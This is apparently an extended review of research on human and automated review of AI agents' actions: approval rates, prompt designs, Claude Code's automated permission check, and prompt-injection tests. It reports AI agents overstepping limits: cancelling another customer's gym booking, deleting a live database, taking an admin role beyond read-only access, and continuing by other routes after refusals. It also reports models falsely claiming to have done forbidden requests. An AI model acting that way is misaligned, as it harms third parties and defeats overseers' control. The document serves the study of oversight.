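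Warnings may also reassure people. Participants who missed an attack often said they trusted AI more after the session, especially if they had received one of the two stronger warnings. Several said the warnings made the system seem well protected. If a payment system warns the bookkeeper about some invoices, the bookkeeper might therefore be less careful with the altered invoice from Marlow Paper, which sets off no warning.

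## What usage data, interviews and incidents show

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the errors, so they knew how many there were to catch, but nobody knows that number in everyday use. A company can count what its users approve, and users can describe how they review, but estimating a miss rate from either requires further assumptions.

### Approvals, plans and skipped prompts

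Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August 2026 post in which Anthropic made its automated check the default. Anthropic thinks many users are clicking through by reflex. It reported a 93% approval rate when it first described the check, so the share of prompts that users refuse has fallen from 7% to 3%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that review is poor, because most requests may be safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are for wrong actions. A reviewer who refuses all 20, and wrongly refuses another 10, approves 97% of the requests and misses no wrong actions. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average catches fewer than one of the 20. A high rate is stronger evidence of poor review if errors are common. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were for wrong actions, 30 refusals could stop at most 30 of them, so the reviewer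 would miss at least 70%. Anthropic did not report how many of the actions were wrong.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This is evidence that people don't approve whatever an agent proposes, but it doesn't show that they should reject far more commands. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have remembered a requirement, and doing so wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried out the plan yet. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers treat planning as a negotiation, questioning the agent's choices and refining the plan over several rounds.

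Careful planning could justify some of the quick approvals that follow, since most commands that carry out an agreed plan should be approved. But reviewing the plan would not have revealed the altered invoice, because the agent changed the account number while carrying out the plan.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. Someone who allows Python because they are tired of approving the same test script may not realize that the rule also covers a script that deletes a database. 62% of users had either bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and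 a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

These habits make the 97% approval rate slightly more worrying. Such rules remove many requests that users would approve anyway, and the people who find prompts most tiresome have probably turned them off. Both should raise the refusal rate for the remaining prompts, yet it is only 3%. But the agents may have become better at proposing acceptable commands.

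### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm that was not prevented. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model graded each session on the two 0-to-10 scales described earlier, one for how severe the harm was (deleting rows from a live database scores 7) and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second scale distinguishes deletions the user ordered from those the agent made on its own initiative.

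Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions under the automated check. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested but did not publish the number of sessions, so readers can't judge how much of the gap could be due to chance.

The larger problem is that users chose their own mode, because the automated check did not become the default until August. Anthropic had told them that the check was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where an agent can most easily do production-level harm. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the reviewers were just as good as the check. Session length could bias the comparison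 the other way, because agents work for longer under the check and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

The flagging may also distort the comparison. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 50 in each contain serious harm that nobody requested. Suppose also that the safety software flags 800 of the manual sessions and 2,000 of the automated ones, perhaps because it also flags dangerous commands that the check blocked. The harmful sessions would then make up about 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of the flagged automated ones, even though both modes let through the same amount of harm.

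A harmful action in a manual session also doesn't prove that somebody approved it. Many users allow all Python commands, so some of these actions may have run without a prompt. The automated check ignores such broad rules, so part of its advantage may come from examining commands that users would never have been shown. The trial with 1,053 testers avoids these problems because it gave the people and the check the same commands, but it took place in a test environment.

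The flagged sessions don't show how convincing the harmful actions looked. An action that the user never requested could get the same grades whether it was a bizarre command or a natural-looking extension of the task. To find out, Anthropic could show graders only what the user saw at the time and ask them whether anything looked wrong. To tell whether users miss severe errors more often than mild ones, it would also need data on the harmful actions that users refused.

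### What developers read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of those, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and they could choose more than one answer:

| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
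| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Take more care when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Take more care when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People may not describe their own habits accurately, and these answers aren't entirely consistent. About 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers, many from online communities about software and AI agents, so they may care more about permissions than most users do.

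The two reasons for taking more care help catch different errors. Caution about deletions and other risky operations should help people catch severe errors, as long as the severity is clear from the type of action. Caution about unexpected requests does little to catch plausible errors, because they look expected. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, which would alarm most people because it is both risky and unexpected. The payment with two swapped digits is also a risky type of action, but the bookkeeper was expecting to pay Marlow Paper.

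Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which makes sense if they are worried about the agent changing something. But an agent can encounter planted instructions in what it reads, so a read request that seems harmless can lead to a harmful request later.

Agents took some unwanted actions without asking for approval. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Refusing requests may not prevent unwanted actions either. Another interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A log would show those requests as refused even if the agent later did the same thing by other means.

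### What developers take as proof

Practitioners also check work after the agent has finished. In the survey, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes themselves, 67% check its logs or stated reasoning, and 39.1% use another tool or agent. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents and identified four shortcuts that can make up such a review.

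Some developers judged the agent's work by the plan. They assumed the agent had followed it, so if the plan looked good, they expected the result to be good. One said he looks at the plan and doesn't care what the agent does in between.

Others relied on test results, which are quicker to read than code. Several acknowledged that this works only if the tests are good, and in some cases the agent had written the tests. The earlier estimate that about 11% of patches that passed their tests were wrong suggests how often people who rely on test results might approve a wrong patch.

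A third shortcut was to skim the agent's output, reasoning or summary for anything odd. One developer checked that the changes matched the reasons the agent had given for them. This check can reveal that an agent strayed from its stated intention, but not that the intention itself was mistaken.

Developers tended to trust the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read all the code, and the lines "looked legit," but he may not have known enough Go to notice a mistake. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed, which is reassuring only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

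All four shortcuts are more likely to miss errors that look correct than other errors. The researchers describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could inspect in full, and none of the developers was simply refusing to check. Developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

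People can't always save their most careful review for high-stakes work, because that work sometimes comes with too little time. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, he would not read anything and would release the code if it worked when he tested it.

The interviews are better evidence that these shortcuts exist than of how common they are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who now leave agents running for hours have much more to review, so they may depend on shortcuts more.

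### A gym waitlist

On August 10, 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had exploited a gym's booking system. According to Information Age, an Australian technology news site, a man named Andrew used OpenClaw, an agent that handles personal chores, to book his morning classes. The agent found a way around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waitlist.

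The agent found that the booking software did not check who was canceling a place. It removed the person at the top of the waitlist and then told Andrew, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1." Andrew had moved from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to put the other customer back, it said it couldn't.

Andrew asked an agent what was possible, and it moved him up a waitlist by cancelling another customer's place. There is no sign that the agent asked for approval first, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the action. So this is not a case of a reviewer missing an error, but a reviewer might easily have missed this one. The prompt "Move you up the waitlist?" would have described exactly what Andrew wanted without mentioning the other customer. He would probably have refused if it had read "Cancel another customer's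 place?"

ASD recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly when they could affect other people. Here, review would have helped only if the approval prompt had mentioned the other customer. Andrew saw the result he had requested, and the harm fell on that customer. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," he wrote on his blog, as quoted in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

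The story comes largely from Andrew's own account. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports that many readers were skeptical for that reason.

### A deleted database and a canceled job

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, approved a step by Claude Code that deleted the school's live database and its recovery snapshots, which held two and a half years of records. He was using the agent to move another of his websites onto the school's infrastructure. Claude had advised against combining the two, according to Tom's Hardware, but he didn't think separate setups were worth the cost and trouble.

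The agent used Terraform, which creates and removes servers, databases and networks. Terraform keeps a record of the resources it manages, called the state, and its destroy command removes everything listed there. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes how several decisions combined. The state was missing from Grigorev's computer, an archived copy was unpacked in the folder the agent was using, and he had turned off permission prompts. Even with the prompts off, he still approved the destroy command himself. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) quotes him as explaining, "That looked logical."

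Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it, and the word "destroy" is a clear warning, but the command doesn't name what it will delete. The same command could remove some unwanted resources or an entire live site, depending on which state was in the folder. The violation was cumulative, like the altered invoice, because a reviewer had to connect the command with the unpacked archive to see the danger.

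The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the loss partly to a lack of manual review. That is fair if review means checking what the command would delete, but not if it means asking a person for permission, because Grigorev had already given it.

Anthropic's internal incident log contains smaller errors of the same kind. One employee told an agent to "cancel my job," meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent searched for jobs with similar names and tried to delete the closest match, although it could have belonged to someone else. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic writes that such an action "looks like reasonable problem-solving" but goes further than the user authorized.

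The automated check blocked the administrative role. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone saw a prompt before the agent tried to delete the job. If a prompt had shown only a job number, the user would have had to look it up to discover that it was the wrong job.

### What incident reports leave out

All these incidents came to light because something went wrong or nearly did. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Such collections leave out the errors that reviewers caught, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors that reviewers miss.

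A list of reported errors can make reviewers' miss rate look much higher than it is. Suppose reviewers face 1,000 wrong actions and catch 900. If people report half of the 100 that get through but only 1% of those caught, the list will contain 50 misses and 9 catches. Misses will then make up about 85% of the reported errors, although reviewers missed only 10% of the wrong actions.

People occasionally report errors they caught. David Loker of the software company CodeRabbit told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that looked perfectly valid but relied on wrong assumptions about the company's system. He said it might have passed a quick review and would have crashed the database. The request to delete the C drive is also known only because researchers interviewed the person who received it.

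Incident reports probably also miss many of the most convincing errors. Grigorev's website went down, so he soon knew something was wrong. If the bookkeeper pays the altered invoice and Marlow Paper is slow to chase its money, the firm may not find out for months. The firm may never find out about a small error an agent makes in a report that nobody checks again. Published incidents therefore tend to involve errors that got past a reviewer and then became obvious.

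A better record would include refused actions along with approved ones. Anthropic's set of 52 real cases in which Claude Code overstepped is a start. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterward. Anthropic hasn't published how many cases fall into each group or how severe they were. Even with those numbers, 52 cases would be too few for a reliable miss rate at each level of severity, and the set would still lack errors that nobody noticed.

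## Tests of interfaces, warnings and automated checks

Incident reports rarely show whether a different approval prompt or an extra check would have stopped an error, but experiments can test this. Once a firm knows that an action's errors are hard to notice, it can give the reviewer better evidence, ask for approval at a better moment, add an automated check, or make mistakes easier to undo. Repeating the same prompt adds little, as explained earlier.

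### Four versions of an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested the four prompt designs described earlier on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one design and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke the user's instructions. The tasks involved email, cloud documents and purchasing, and some had 12 steps.

The two most detailed designs contained the same facts. One listed events in time order, while the other stated their combined effect and linked it to the underlying events. In one such statement, the reviewer read that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer then had to decide whether this was allowed.

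| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with a linked statement of consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

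Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is unclear whether rearranging that information also helped. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

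People with more information also refused more harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from greater suspicion. By the formulas given earlier, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the linked statement, while the threshold for refusing fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. If only the threshold had changed, people would still have approved about 43% of the unsafe requests when refusing as many harmless ones as the linked-statement group did. Greater suspicion therefore accounts for roughly 12 points of the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals, and being better at telling the requests apart accounts for the rest.

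If 20 of every 1,000 requests were wrong, people shown the linked statement would stop about six more of them than people shown the short description, but would also refuse 57 more good requests. That is a good trade for $10,000 payments but a poor one for $50 payments. The real gain might be smaller, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The linked statement was meant to help most with cumulative violations:

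| Type of violation | Approved with the log | Approved with the linked statement |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 of 40 (25%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 (36%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |

With both designs, people approved cumulative violations more often than the other type. The linked statement reduced approvals of both types by similar amounts, but these groups are too small to show whether it helps more with one type. In 30 decisions where the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven with either design. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

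The statements in this experiment were always correct, but a real product would need software to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does without relying on the agent's account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor records as possible sources everything the agent read to make it. It then compares the action's combined effect with the user's instruction.

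In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other six. It falsely flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. When it could block actions by itself, the number of attacks that caused harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small AI model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

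This monitor might still miss the altered invoice. It would correctly record that the payment file came from Marlow Paper's invoice, but a list of sources doesn't show that the agent copied the account number wrongly.

### A display that made people more confident

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who ran the aquarium task described earlier, also tested three new ways to summarize an agent's finished work with twelve people. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary was tested on different tasks.

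The researchers then added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record and tested this combined display on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the combined display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
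| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they accepted just as many wrong answers and felt more confident about them. Their accuracy rose slightly, entirely because they rejected fewer right answers. The counts of accepted wrong answers are calculated from the published averages. The study had only 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain.

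The tick marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's own record, so if the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by taking their facts from an independent recorder. A tick beside "account number matches invoice" would help the bookkeeper only if something other than the agent had compared the numbers.

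### When to ask

A firm can also change when the agent asks for confirmation. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents. They typically checked the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Most disliked checking only at the end. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task correctly about 35% of the time.

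Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses when to ask so that the task takes the least time on average. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to one step and will next check it at a later step. The expected time from there has three parts:

- the time the next check takes
- if everything is right, the shortest expected time for the remaining steps
- if something is wrong, the time to find the first mistake and redo the work from there, plus the shortest expected time for whatever remains

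The model weights the last two parts by their probabilities. It starts from the end of the task, where the user always checks, and works backward to find the best place for the next check after each step. In the paper's five-step example, the agent is least reliable on the first two steps. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best schedule is for the user to confirm again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

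The researchers tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The scheduled checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred them to a single check at the end. The scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

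The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that users need to review the steps in order, that errors carry forward, and that time is the only burden. It also treats every step before a confirmed one as correct. This last assumption fails when errors look plausible. Even in the eight-person study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts. If the bookkeeper confirms the payment file just after the agent has altered the account number, the model will treat the number as correct, and any later search for a mistake will start after the alteration and miss it.

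Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for factors such as financial cost and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions no matter how reliable the agent seems.

### What Claude Code's check receives

An automated check acts as a second reviewer. It doesn't lose concentration after 50 prompts, but it can judge only the information it receives.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code can read files and edit files inside the current project without an automated check. A language model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from this model so that they can't lead it to approve a bad action. It also withholds tool outputs, because attackers can plant instructions in them.

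The check has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's work. A quick first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
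| Real actions beyond the user's authorization missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the check far less disruptive but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Because the 17% is based on only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The action seemed to fit the request, and a person might approve it for much the same reason.

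A check with these inputs would probably approve the altered invoice too. It would receive the bookkeeper's request to pay the bills and the command to pay Marlow Paper, but not the supplier's email, because a tool returned it.

The check can catch more attacks when given selected information. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the check more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

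Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic also did not report whether the improved check blocked more harmless actions.

In another test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. The effect of a check is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review.

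### Limits that nobody stated

Automated checks do much worse when a request doesn't set clear limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such requests, which involved canceling jobs, restarting services, and deleting files or code branches. Each request had a clear aim but left open which targets the agent could touch or how much risk it could take.

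The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the unauthorized ones got past the check. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which the check never examined. Among the 160 actions it examined, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so it did not distinguish between them.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checks missed between 54% and 93% of unauthorized actions. But 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only that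 user's own files, but the user had not mentioned this limit.

The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checks judge the same actions again:

| Product | Unauthorized actions missed, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

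Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, so the improvement did not come simply from blocking more actions. A stronger model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's check missed 1 of 24 unauthorized actions instead of 10, but only because the model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, it blocked 134, up from 23.

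Giving automated checks the results returned by tools helped only when the limits on the agent's actions were also stated. In a common test with several models, checks without stated limits missed 58% of unauthorized actions, and 62% when they also received the tool results. With the limits stated, they missed 9%, and adding the tool results reduced this to 2%. For example, to enforce a rule against canceling a colleague's job, a check needs both the rule and information about who owns the job.

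Clear limits also improved the agents' own behavior. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues had taken the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user may not think of an important limit until an agent has crossed it.

Codex's check rates separately how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. When the limits were stated, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorized actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium risk, usually because they seemed small or reversible. The lower risk rating led it to approve these 16 despite their low authorization ratings.

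### Whether people and models miss the same actions

In the trial with 1,053 testers, people were more likely to miss the commands that Claude Code's check also missed. But those commands were all clearly dangerous, so the trial can't show whether people and models miss the same plausible errors. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest some overlap, because both their reviewers and their monitor missed cumulative violations more often than local ones, although they tested people and the monitor on different sets of cases.

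Whether a person or a model is better at catching an error probably depends largely on why the error is hard to notice. If neither has the supplier's email, both will approve the altered invoice. If the error is in a long, tedious log, a model may do better because it can read all of it. A person may do better when the relevant rule is unwritten. The user in the file-deletion example might object on seeing a colleague's name, even though the request didn't mention ownership.

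A firm therefore gains most from a second reviewer that has information the first one lacks.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

Each remedy changes different terms of the expected-harm model described earlier:

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Effect on the altered invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, breaks and planted errors | Whether the reviewer examines the action, and how readily they refuse | Little, if the original invoice is not available |
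| Independent entry from the original invoice | Whether the reviewer can notice the error | Exposes the wrong number |
| Limits stated in advance | How often the agent oversteps, and what a check can notice | Little, if the agent miscopied the number |
| Undo or a delay before payment | How much an error costs | Helps if someone notices in time |

HAT-Lab's interrupting alert shows how little a warning may do, since people who received it still noticed only a quarter of the attacks.

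Airports have long used planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Screeners tend to flag items less readily when they are rare, and the added images counter this by making threats more common. They also give screeners feedback on their performance. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, operators whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

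Suppose a bookkeeper reviews 1,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong, and the firm adds 100 planted errors. About 10% of the payments would then be wrong instead of 1%. If the bookkeeper responded as people did in the luggage experiment described earlier, they would miss 16% of errors instead of 30%, so one or two real errors would be approved instead of three. The firm would pay for 100 extra reviews and probably for more false alarms. It would also have to ensure that no planted payment could be sent.

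Convincing errors are hard to plant in a test. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into psychology papers, but the first set was too easy to reveal differences between models. To make subtler errors, the researchers often had to delete text, such as a sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. Similarly, a firm that tests its bookkeeper by planting only payments to strange payees would overestimate how well the bookkeeper catches errors.

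Tests can also count an error as caught when the reviewer rejected the action for some other reason. Siu and colleagues found that models sometimes claimed to have carried out a forbidden request without doing so, and their benchmark counted this as a correct refusal. A firm should therefore ask reviewers why they rejected an action that contained a planted error.

Independent verification is more promising for the altered invoice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends requiring an independent judgment before showing the agent's recommendation when the decision matters and the reviewer is likely to check it only superficially. The bookkeeper could type the account number from the supplier's original invoice, and software could compare it with the agent's number. This makes the bookkeeper examine the right evidence and would expose both the altered invoice and the swapped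 digits.

The earlier flight experiment offers indirect support, because students without the aid missed far fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce. But retyping every number would take much of the time the agent saves, so the firm might require it only for new or changed accounts. Retyping would also not help if a criminal had sent the invoice.

Undo reduces the harm from errors that reviewers miss, but not the share they miss. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, recommends that agents provide checkpoints and a way to reverse their actions, so that developers don't have to catch every problem beforehand. This suits code better than payments, and somebody still has to notice the error. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

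The same study recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that users should be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach. The agent and its check could then apply that refusal as a limit on later actions.

### A proposal to support reviewers' judgment

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a broader set of measures for organizations and agent developers. Some require more deliberate effort from reviewers, such as recording their own decision before seeing the agent's or stating what assumption an approval rests on. Others save reviewers' attention by grouping related actions and letting software check whatever doesn't require judgment. They also proposed breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and not letting people approve actions they benefit from.

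Many of these measures address fatigue, distraction and loss of skill. They should make reviewers more likely to examine an action, but a rested bookkeeper still can't find a wrong account number without something to compare it with. Recording a decision first could help if the bookkeeper has to consult the original invoice to make that decision.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records are necessary, but argue that they are not enough because people seldom study every detail and explanations can increase misplaced trust. The display that made people more confident in wrong answers supports this concern. But in the four-prompt experiment, most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from better information, without breaks or training.

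They also expect people to adapt less easily to agents than they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent asks for permission to act. This is plausible, but their proposal is based on research into other kinds of automation, and they did not test the measures together on people who approve agents' actions.

Some of the measures involve monitoring reviewers. An organization could plant errors, or track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. The measurements could also become unreliable, because a bookkeeper who knows that the firm times each review can leave the prompt open for a minute and then approve it unread.
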